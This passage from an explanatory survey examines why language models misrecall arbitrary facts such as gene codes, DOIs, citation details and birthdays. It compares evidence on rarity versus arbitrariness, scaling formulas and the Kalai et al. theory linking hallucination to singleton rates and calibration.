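| Wikidata | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-4's 12.7% accuracy on the Gene Ontology isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 33.3%, because the two studies asked about different codes. Bombieri and colleagues used the whole catalogue, including codes that hardly anyone writes down, whereas Pericharla and colleagues left out codes with no recorded use. An accuracy figure for "gene codes" therefore means little unless you know how the researchers chose the codes.

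The models scored highest on ICD-10 codes, which are also the least arbitrary of the four because their first letter depends on the kind of disease. ICD-10 codes also appear most often beside their labels on web pages. Within both ICD-10 and the Gene Ontology, the models did better on codes that often appear on the same page as their label, so rarity, rather than arbitrariness, may again be the explanation.

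The wrong answers showed patterns. GPT-4 gave only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 concepts in the Gene Ontology, and Pythia-12B gave just 30 for the 15,543 concepts in Uberon. When GPT-4 gave a wrong Gene Ontology code, the name of the concept that code belonged to shared, on average, about a third of its words with the name in the question. For instance, "heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of their four distinct words.

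Names in the Gene Ontology reuse many words, so some overlap would occur by chance. But the overlap for Pythia-12B, which was almost always wrong, was only about 15%, so GPT-4 seems to have learned roughly which codes go with which topics without learning the exact pairs. In ICD-10, the names attached to GPT-4's wrong codes shared almost no words with the right ones.

### One record, field by field

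In a reference to an academic paper, the title describes the paper's contents, but the authors' names and the volume and page numbers don't. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested which parts of a reference a model gets right. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, to suggest five papers on each of 20 computer science topics without searching, then checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper.

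The wrong references often combined pieces of real ones. One was titled "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and listed Ian Goodfellow and colleagues as authors. Goodfellow's group published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, but neither has that subtitle, which sounds like one from a survey article.

Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appears in a model's training data, and examined the 68 partly wrong references field by field. As citation counts rose, titles and first authors became more accurate early on. Journal names and full co-author lists were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers.

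This order doesn't simply follow meaning, because the model learned first authors' names early even though they are as arbitrary as page numbers. Perhaps this is because people write "Goodfellow et al." when they discuss the paper, omitting the other names. The model got co-authors' names right much later, although they are the same kind of fact. The scoring widened this gap, because one wrong name made the whole list of co-authors wrong.

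Niimi was too generous in estimating that the model reproduces references almost perfectly once a paper has more than about 1,200 citations. That figure is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references, and all four errors that Niimi prints for comparison involve papers with more citations, including one with 19,612.

### Are publication years really so hard?

Unlike the other fields, the year was no more accurate for highly cited papers than for rarely cited ones (the correlation between accuracy and citations was 0.04). Niimi concludes that the model hardly memorizes years and instead picks a year when research on the topic was active.

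A simpler explanation is that the prompt may well have led the model to give 2023 as the year for older papers. The request was for "recent academic papers" and included a sample record with the year 2023. All four of the printed errors are dated 2023, though the real papers appeared in 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

The wrong volume numbers fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 gave volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM* for the Goodfellow paper, which should be the 2023 volume, since the journal was on volume 63 in 2020. It placed another paper in volume 36 of the NeurIPS conference proceedings, which also belongs to 2023, since volume 33 appeared in 2020 and volume 34 in 2021. The model seems to have generated the year first and then a volume to match. Some of the volume errors may therefore also come from the prompt, and a volume number is not very arbitrary once the journal and year are known.

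The model did not give 2023 every time. One partly wrong reference has the correct year, 2022, and the fully correct references that Niimi prints are dated 2020 or 2021. The field-by-field analysis leaves out fully correct references, which makes the year look harder to learn than it is. Running the test again without the word "recent", and with a different year in the sample record, would show how much of the result comes from the prompt. As it stands, the experiment gives little reason to believe that years are harder to learn than page numbers.

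### Publication codes and philosophers' birthdays

Many academic papers also have a registry number, the digital object identifier (DOI). The first part shows which organization registered it, and the rest is usually impossible to guess. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from 2025, the title, authors and year of 50 publications about COVID-19 and asked for the remaining details. The model left the DOI blank for 38 publications and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs led nowhere, and four led to other publications.

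The model did better with the type of publication, which it got right for 35 of the 50, but there were only three types to choose from. It usually gave the publication date as January 1 of the correct year, but the year was in the prompt, so this doesn't test its memory for years.

Boudourides also asked the same model about 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. Wikidata matched 58.5% of the countries of citizenship the model gave but only 25.8% of the birth dates, even though the matching rule accepted some dates with the right year and month but the wrong day. For Kuno Fischer, a German philosopher born on July 23, 1824, the model gave April 22, 1824. That answer puts Fischer in the right generation, but the birthday is three months off.

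However, the more meaningful facts did not always score higher. Only 18.5% of the fields of work and 14.4% of the birthplaces matched. The score for fields of work is low partly because a field can have several reasonable descriptions, and the comparison rejected many that differed from Wikidata's wording. The low score for birthplaces is harder to attribute to scoring. A town of birth is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, and there are far more towns than days in the year, whereas a philosopher's country has few plausible values and often follows from the name or language. The results for philosophers therefore fit a division between easily guessed and hard-to-guess facts better than one between meaningful and arbitrary facts.

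### Counting errors that are not there

Some apparent errors in identifiers come from the checking software. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work, and blamed invented references. The revised version, İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdraws that figure and puts the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012.

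Most of the difference came from errors in extracting references from PDF files. Extraction often drops the spaces between words, so İlter's program treated a DOI and the text after it as one identifier, which did not work. Of the 154 citations that the first audit listed as having broken DOIs, 116 had stray text attached to the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short. In other cases, the program extracted pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 citations it flagged as "phantoms" were fabricated.

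The program had also failed to read any references from 16 of the 50 papers, and these contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. İlter found most of the fabrications only by reading the entries. Nine of the fabrications mixed details of real works with false ones. Two of these nine had a real paper's correct preprint number with invented authors and an altered title, so a working identifier doesn't guarantee that the rest of a reference is right.

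This audit covers published reference lists, which people may have written with or without a model, so it doesn't measure what models recall. It also doesn't undermine the experiments above, which took the codes directly from the models' answers. But the results of those experiments also depend on how strictly researchers compare answers. When Boudourides varied the matching rule for publication dates, the score on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.10, when only the exact date counted, to 0.96, when any date in the right year counted. Researchers have fewer such choices when they compare registry numbers.

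### Results from newer models

All the models discussed so far date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones can be much better at this kind of recall. The clearest evidence comes from a test of whether models can name the study behind an economic finding. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from papers in eight leading economics and finance journals, and its comparison now includes models from 2026. A typical question describes a setting, such as a rise in the minimum wage during a regional recession, and asks whether the study found the effect to be positive, negative, mixed or absent.

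For 68 of these questions, each from a different paper, the researchers also asked 19 models to name the paper, without letting them search. They gave the models the setting but not the result. A model succeeded if it correctly gave the title, the journal and at least one author.

| Model | Year of release | Named the study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 47.1% |
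| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 77.9% |

Most models could rarely name the study a finding came from. The 12 commercial models named 22.7% of the studies on average, and the seven with downloadable weights named 0.6%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro named 53 of the 68, so the best models no longer fail so often. Release date isn't the only factor, since GPT-5.2 came out later than Gemini 2.5 Pro and named far fewer studies.

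Models' ability to name a study had no consistent link to whether they got its finding right. Within individual models, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 68 questions. GPT-5.2 could name only five of the studies but predicted about 73% of the findings correctly on the full set of questions.

This only partly resembles a person who knows all about someone but can't recall the name, because a model can often work out the direction of an effect without remembering the study. It has only four answers to choose from, and positive effects are the most common. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, scored 57% on the economics questions, apparently by answering "positive" nearly every time. Naming one of the 2,595 papers in the collection takes about 11 bits of information, while choosing among the four answers takes at most 2 bits on average.

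*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Niimi reports that both models still invented papers in the test, which covered 1,000 references. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found a more encouraging result for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026. Given a paper's details, the model had to suggest 20 relevant references, and more of them could be confirmed when it reasoned for longer. The model could choose which papers to suggest, so the extra reasoning may have helped it to avoid doubtful ones rather than to remember more.

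Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with economics papers doesn't show that it would do equally well with gene numbers. Papers in leading journals have descriptive titles, and many writers discuss them by name, whereas few write down a gene's registry number.

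## Is the cause arbitrariness, or only rarity?

In the gene study by Pericharla and colleagues, models recalled symbols better than registry numbers. The symbols were more meaningful, but they were also about 9,300 times as common in print, so either difference could explain the result.

An earlier study has the same problem. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) gave GPT-4 the names of about 4,000 human proteins and asked for each one's gene symbol and accession number, a code of letters and digits from the protein database UniProtKB. They also asked for HPO and GO codes.

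| Label | Average appearances in PubMed Central | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| HPO code | 1 | 8% |
| GO code | 17 | 33% |
| Accession number | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | 11,366 | 95% |

Accuracy rises with the count in every row, so rarity alone could account for the table. Rarity would also explain why GPT-4 knew nearly half of the accession numbers, which are as arbitrary as the HPO codes. But the gene symbols differ from the other labels in type as well as frequency, and the study has no rare symbols to compare with equally rare codes. When the researchers sorted the symbols into 20 groups by count, even the rarest groups averaged more than 100 appearances.

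These counts probably exaggerate the difference in exposure because they include every appearance of a label, whether or not the name is nearby. Authors use a gene symbol on its own throughout an article, but they usually write a code to identify a term, so the term is likely to be next to it. Some symbols are also ordinary words, such as CAT for the catalase gene. In a model's training data, symbols may therefore have appeared beside their names much less than 9,300 times as often as numbers appeared beside theirs.

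### Comparing codes of the same kind

Rarity is easier to study among labels that are all equally arbitrary. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer factual questions better when more training documents mention the person or thing asked about. For codes, accuracy is more closely tied to how often the code itself appears than to how often the term it stands for does. Do and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on an HPO code had a correlation of 0.33 with the number of articles containing the code, but only 0.03 with the number containing the term.

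Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested this on a larger scale. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 HPO terms. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama got 9.3%. On average, a term appeared 30,903 times in PubMed Central and its code appeared 1.1 times, so the models had plenty of text about the terms but hardly any that gave their codes.

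About 40% of the HPO terms had never been used to annotate a disease in the catalogue's own records. Only 0.3% of the answers for these terms were correct, compared with an implied 15% or so for the rest. The pattern was similar for 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for cell structures, where 0.4% of the answers were correct for unused terms and the overall scores imply between 36% and 39% for the others. Hier and colleagues also ran a regression on nine features of each term and code. Measures of how often people had used a code predicted success best, while the term's length and place in the hierarchy mattered little.

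About a third of HPO codes begin with three zeros, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination of movement), and both models recalled these codes more often than usage alone predicted. Hier and colleagues suggest that the zeros help because tokenizers split such codes into predictable pieces. Other possible reasons are that these codes leave only four digits to remember instead of seven, or that low numbers belong to older terms, which have had more time to spread online. None of these explanations fits the Gene Ontology very well, because leading zeros made almost no difference there. But if the effect in HPO comes from the shorter number, exposure isn't the only thing that affects recall.

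### A formula for size and rarity

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured both rarity and model size. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. A program compared the references with online catalogues, and another model judged their relevance. Each reference received a quality score, with 1 meaning fully correct and relevant. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, so the other authors tested it against human reviewers, who agreed with it in 94% of their ratings.

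For 16 of the models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, this formula fitted the scores best:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of academic works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

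For a model with 405 billion parameters, the logarithm of 405 is 2.61, so size contributes 1.48 × 2.61 = 3.86. Climate change has about 1,200,000 works, which contribute 0.46 × 6.08 = 2.80. The sum is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, which σ converts to a predicted quality of 0.81. Rural dropout prevention has only 32 works, which contribute 0.69, so the sum is −0.64 and the predicted quality is 0.35.

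DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, showed a similar gap, though it was not one of the 16. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention.

In the formula, size can also make up for rarity. Multiplying a model's parameters by ten adds 1.48 inside the brackets, as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Larger models did recall less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

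Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A model represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Recalling one fact then partly activates others, and this interference is the noise. In a space with N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less noise. A fact's signal grows as the fact appears more often in training, and the model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the noise.

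Quality therefore depends on the ratio of signal to noise. If both change as powers of frequency and size, the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of log S and log P, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues present this as motivation for the formula, not as proof, and other accounts could lead to the same curve. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points.

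All the answers in this study were references, so rarity seems to reduce recall even when the kind of fact stays the same. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S mixes the number of facts about a topic with how often each one appears. A model that lists ten works on climate change can choose the most famous of more than a million, whereas ten works on rural dropout prevention are nearly a third of everything on the topic. The researchers also could not change the models' training data, so they can't rule out that something else about well-covered topics makes references on those topics easier to recall.

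### Equal exposure, unequal recall

If rarity alone explained the errors, a model should learn arbitrary and meaningful facts equally well after seeing them equally often. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested this with a very small version of BERT, an early language model from Google that learns by filling in blanks. They trained it from scratch on invented facts, which let them control how often it saw each one.

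In one experiment, a model trained on random facts that each appeared between 1 and 100 times. It learned about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. Frequency alone caused this difference, because nothing else distinguished the common facts from the rare ones.

In another experiment, Kassner and colleagues gave some of the facts a pattern, or schema, by sorting the invented entities into groups. The members of a group shared a list of ten possible attributes, much as primates share a list of typical foods, and each member had about half of them. They then added exceptions with randomly chosen attributes, like a primate that eats something no other primate does. Every fact appeared once in the training text. The model learned all of the facts that fitted the schema, but only about 80% of the exceptions.

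Counting bits helps explain the difference. There were 2,250 attributes, so storing a randomly chosen one takes 11.1 bits. For facts that fit the schema, the model can learn the group's list of ten attributes once and then store only which of them each member has. That takes ten yes-or-no choices, or 10 bits, per member. Each member has about five of the attributes, so each fact takes about 2 bits.

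When the researchers included ten copies of each exception, the extra exposure made up for the missing pattern and the model learned the exceptions perfectly, but its accuracy on the other facts fell to about 90%. An exception differs somewhat from an arbitrary identifier, though, because the model has to learn it against the expectation that the group creates, while a gene's registry number doesn't contradict anything. The model was also tiny, with a single layer, so the size of the effect may be very different in a modern one.

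### Titles, keywords and numbers

Research on document identifiers tests this question with real text. Some systems train a language model to name the document that contains an answer, without searching. Their designers can choose what to call each document, and the choice greatly affects how well the system works.

In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of identifier using a collection of about 22,700 scientific papers. They trained a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on the papers, with an identifier at the end of each. Then they gave the model the text of a paper and checked how high it ranked the right identifier.

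| Identifier | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Title, without this training | 9.7% | 46.3% |
| Title | 53.3% | 75.3% |
| Keywords from a hierarchy of topics | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| Field, then keywords | 28.7% | 47.7% |
| Keywords, then field | 26.7% | 45.3% |
| Number | 2.0% | 21.7% |

A program had assigned the numbers by sorting the papers into ten groups by similarity, then repeatedly dividing each group in the same way. Each digit marked the group at one level, so papers on similar subjects had numbers that began with the same digits. Random numbers would presumably have been at least as hard to learn, but Huang and colleagues did not include them in this test.

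The model had the same number of documents to tell apart in every condition, so neither exposure nor the number of alternatives explains why titles did so much better. But the test doesn't measure memory alone, because the model was given the paper and could often recognize a fitting title even without training. Training raised the share of titles ranked first by about 44 percentage points, and some of that gain may come from the model getting better at matching titles to papers.

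Titles and numbers also differ in ways other than arbitrariness. Huang and colleagues point out that a title is fluent text like the text models see throughout training, while a string of digits is an unusual way to end a paper. They add that numbers might do relatively better in larger collections, where a model has less capacity for each document. However, like *CitePretrain*, *On Synthetic Data Strategies for Domain-Specific Generative Retrieval* (2025) favors words. It mainly uses lists of keywords to identify documents, and gives their better performance as one reason.

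### How much a meaningful code gives away

A numeric code can be partly predictable if it depends on what it names. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, trained models to answer a search query, such as "nyt connections", with a two-number code for the web page the user wants. They derived each code from the page's address and its most popular queries. Similar pages tend to share the first number, and the second number distinguishes pages that share the first.

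Xu and colleagues measured how well models could guess one of these codes before learning it, though they did not compare the codes with arbitrary ones. They taught the models the coding system on 8 million pages, then tested them on other pages. The models ranked the right page first for 11% to 24% of queries, depending on the model and the number of pages. By contrast, practice with some gene numbers had given Llama almost no ability to produce others.

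Picking one page out of 32 million takes 24.9 bits. Before training on the target pages, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed only 10.6 more bits on average. The pattern in the codes therefore supplied more than half of the information, and the model had to memorize only the rest. Some of this advantage may arise because Xu and colleagues made each page's code from popular queries, which could include the test query.

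The researchers also tested the effect of having more alternatives. They trained models on 2 million, 8 million or 32 million pages, with exactly two exposures to each query-page pair, and tested them on the same 20,000 pairs. The 4-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first for 78.9% of the test pairs with 2 million pages, 64.0% with 8 million and 37.9% with 32 million.

As the collection grew, the second number became harder to guess because more pages shared the same first number. The larger runs also lasted longer, which left more time for the models to forget early pairs. A lack of room in the model had little to do with the decline. When Xu and colleagues compared pairs followed by equal amounts of training, the models learned the first number no worse with 32 million pages than with 8 million. A large set of alternatives can therefore cause errors even when exposure stays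 the same, as one of the four possible causes predicts.

### Exposure that a count misses

Arbitrariness and rarity are hard to separate partly because text can support a meaningful fact without stating it. Suppose a model reads that many tumors carry damaged copies of TP53, that mice without the gene develop cancer early, and that people who inherit a faulty copy have a high risk of cancer. Each of these findings makes it more probable that TP53 suppresses tumors, but none helps the model recall the gene's HGNC identifier, 11998, which it can learn only from text that contains it.

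A simple way to express this is to add the two kinds of support:

effective exposures = n + w × m

Here n is the number of passages that state the fact, m is the number of related passages, and w is how much a related passage helps compared with a direct statement. Suppose 3 passages state what a gene does, 200 others are related, and each related passage helps 5% as much as a direct statement. The gene's function then has 3 + 0.05 × 200 = 13 effective exposures. A purely arbitrary number that appears in 3 passages has only 3 effective exposures, because w is zero.

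In the schema experiment, one appearance was enough for a fact that fitted the schema. Exceptions needed more than one to reach the same accuracy, and ten were enough. In that small model, support from related facts therefore replaced at most about nine extra appearances. The figure would be different in another model or with a different amount to learn.

Xu and colleagues found something similar for web pages. After training on a query once, one of their models ranked the right page first 44.2% of the time if the page had been in the collection from early on, but only 10.1% of the time if it had been added later. The early pages had a median of 98 different queries in the training data, compared with two for the later pages. Much of the early pages' advantage came from the model's exposure to their codes through other queries. When the researchers compared pages whose codes had appeared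 equally often, the gap shrank to 2 to 5 percentage points.

The variety of the exposures matters too. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 3.8 million pages, with 16 exposures per page. One model saw two queries for each page eight times each, and the other saw 16 different queries once each. On new queries for the same pages, the model trained on varied queries ranked the right page first 30.6% of the time, against 18.6% for the other. On the two repeated queries, the model trained on repetition did so 79.3% of the time, against 24.5% for the model trained on varied queries. Two labels that appear equally often may therefore differ in how easily a model can recall them, if one has appeared in many contexts and the other only in copies of the same database line.

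Arbitrariness also makes labels rare, because authors seldom print a code such as HGNC:11998, which would mean nothing to most readers. Hier and colleagues recommend that authors print codes beside the terms they identify. This should help models learn more codes, though they would still have to learn each one separately.

### What would separate the two causes

Studies of existing models show that rarity matters among labels of the same kind. Controlled experiments show that facts without a pattern are harder to learn at equal exposure, but not how much of the gap between gene symbols and gene numbers this explains. The closest test fine-tuned Llama on each gene label 100 times, and the model learned nearly all of the symbols and almost none of the numbers. But it already knew most of the symbols before fine-tuning, so the comparison was not equal.

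The gene symbols studied by Do and colleagues leave the same doubt. GPT-4's accuracy on them did not correlate with how often they appeared. The researchers suggest that the symbols have become almost like words, and that their resemblance to the full names makes them easier to recall. Alternatively, even the rarest symbols may have been common enough for GPT-4 to learn most of them, in which case more exposure could hardly improve the score.

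A better test would copy the Baker/baker experiment and use the same labels in both conditions. Researchers could invent several thousand genes and give each a name and a matching symbol. For half of the genes, they would shuffle the symbols so that each gene got one that matched another gene's name. The labels in both halves would have the same length, format and overall frequency, and only the link between name and symbol would differ. The researchers would train separate models on each pair 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and test a model not trained on the pairs to measure how many of the matching symbols can be guessed.

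If the shuffled symbols caught up after more exposures, the results would show how many extra exposures a model needs when the pattern is missing. If they remained behind even after 1,000 exposures, the number of exposures alone could not explain the gap. Adding passages that describe what the genes do, without giving their symbols, would test whether related text helps a model learn an arbitrary label.

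## Why does training lead models to guess facts that follow no pattern?

A model that has not learned a gene's registry number usually gives a number anyway, though it could answer "I don't know." In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, ranging from 2002 to 2007. The correct year was 2001.

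Errors in the training text cause some false answers, but Kalai and Vempala argued in 2023 that a model would make things up even if all of that text were true. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

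This argument applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would predict text badly. If a biography reads "She was born on", a date will almost certainly follow, and training penalizes the model heavily if it gave that date a very low probability. A model that hasn't learned the date therefore spreads probability over many possible dates, and when it writes a biography, it produces a specific birthday that is almost always wrong.

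### From writing statements to judging them

To turn this intuition into a proof, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are false and are chosen uniformly at random from all plausible false statements.

Any language model can take this test without extra training, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible false statements, a probability above 1/E counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything lower counts as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

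error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgment rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones, so V/E is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber truths. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the only plausible statements are 365 that each give a different date for a stranger's birthday. One is true and 364 are false, so the cutoff is 1/364. A model with no information about the stranger gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff, so every date is classified as invalid. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so the misjudgment rate is 50%. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2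 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is also 99.7%, since it writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

The factor of 2 arises because each misjudgment adds about twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in judging. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/E, whereas the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. Suppose the model also rejects true statements that make up 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the test. A calibrated model then devotes about 20% of its output to statements that each have a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of that 20% must be false, because there are too few true statements to fill much of it at such low probabilities.

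### Why a model can't judge an unseen birthday

A model can reject "Greatings" as a misspelling without having seen it, because English spelling has regularities. But arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, the trained model would be the same whichever date was right.

One can therefore imagine training the model first and choosing the birthday afterwards by rolling a 365-sided die. The model will get half of the test wrong on average, however it has sorted the dates into valid and invalid. If it accepts every date, it is wrong about the false half, and if it rejects every date, it is wrong about the true half. If it accepts 100 dates, it has a 100 in 365 chance of accepting the true date and the same chance of accepting a randomly chosen false one, so its acceptance of a date is no evidence that the date is true.

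### Estimating what the training text left out

A calibrated model's error rate therefore depends on how often it has to supply a birthday missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but Alan Turing devised a method for estimating their share, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of examples in a sample that appear exactly once.

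Suppose a sample contains ten birthday mentions, of which five are Einstein's, three are Marie Curie's, and two belong to little-known people who appear once each. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that its person doesn't appear in the other nine. An eleventh mention is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

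Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, not counting "I don't know" as an answer, divided by the total number of training examples. Half of the four people in the sample appear once, but the singleton rate is 20% because it is a share of mentions rather than people.

The estimate is very accurate for large samples. A bound that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003 implies that, with 100 million independent examples, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within 0.06 percentage points of the true share.

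Singletons are a sign that other facts are missing from the sample, but a model doesn't have to get the singletons themselves wrong. A model that memorized everything it saw would know the birthdays of both little-known people in the sample, and would guess only for people the sample left out.

### The lower and upper limits

Putting these steps together gives a lower limit on the error rate of any model trained on N examples of arbitrary facts. It holds with a probability of at least 99%:

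error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sample, and ln is the natural logarithm.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the calculation is:

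| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | given | 20.00% |
| Allowance for valid responses | 2/364 | −0.55% |
| Allowance for chance | (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 | −1.46% |
| Lower limit, before subtracting δ | | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues write that they would expect base models to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong in such a case, an estimate that leaves out the small corrections.

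They also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. An efficient learning method exists whose error rate, again with at least 99% probability, satisfies

error rate ≤ sr − sr/(E + 1) + 13/√N

where E is now the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For the same birthdays, this comes to 20% − 0.05% + 0.13%, or 20.1%. The method memorizes every answer in the training data. For all other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as the source of the training text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

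These percentages are averages over all questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the training text. The memorizing model makes mistakes only about people it has not seen, and when it names a date for one of them, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the overall error rate will be higher.

The number of alternatives hardly matters once it is large. With 44,399 wrong numbers for each gene instead of 364 wrong dates for each person, the lower limit would rise only from 18.0% to 18.5%, because a guessed birthday is already very likely to be wrong.

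The number of examples matters more. With 10,000 examples instead of 100 million, the allowance for chance grows to 90%, and the lower limit falls below zero. The theorem may therefore give no useful figure for rarely printed identifiers, although a model would still have to guess any it had never seen.

### What the limit depends on

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each answer, and that the questions come from the same source as the training examples. They expect error rates to be higher when these conditions fail.

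The argument assumes that answers are random and independent, so a model can do better if they follow a pattern. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about what people had for lunch, which a model should invent less often if many people eat the same thing every day. But a weak pattern helps little. The alphabetical order of the older gene numbers narrows the options for TP53 to about 2,400, and a guess among that many is still almost certain to be wrong.

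The limit is also useful only when a question has many possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one, so the formula's second term is 2, or 200%, which makes the limit uninformative.

The most important assumption is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak version of this property. Suppose that answers with probabilities above the cutoff make up 70% of a model's output but only 60% of real text. The gap, δ, is 10 percentage points. Slightly lowering the probabilities of these answers and raising the others would make the model's predictions fit the text better, so training should close the gap. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss under this adjustment, so δ is zero once no such adjustment can reduce the loss.

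OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities the base model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on an exam differs from calibration in the statements a model generates, which is much harder to measure because a fact can be stated in many ways.

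### Regular facts and models that abstain

The Is-It-Valid formula applies to every kind of statement, but it implies errors only where the model misjudges which statements are valid. A good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, including many it has never seen, so its misjudgment rate and the lower limit on its error rate are both close to zero. The capitals of countries follow no pattern, but the 2026 paper points out that most of them appear many times in training text. Their singleton rate is therefore about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

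A model can also avoid the limit by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated. In the birthday example, a model with no errors must have a δ of at least 18%, because it outputs "I don't know" much more often than that answer appears in its training text. Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text would not be enough, since a calibrated base model abstains only as often as those answers appear and guesses the rest of the time.

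Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished chatbot, because developers can train a base model further to abstain when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues argue, though, that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining.

### Experiments with facts that appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, who reviewed the paper, they call a fact that appears exactly once a "monofact".

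Their first experiments used bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated another 10,000. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

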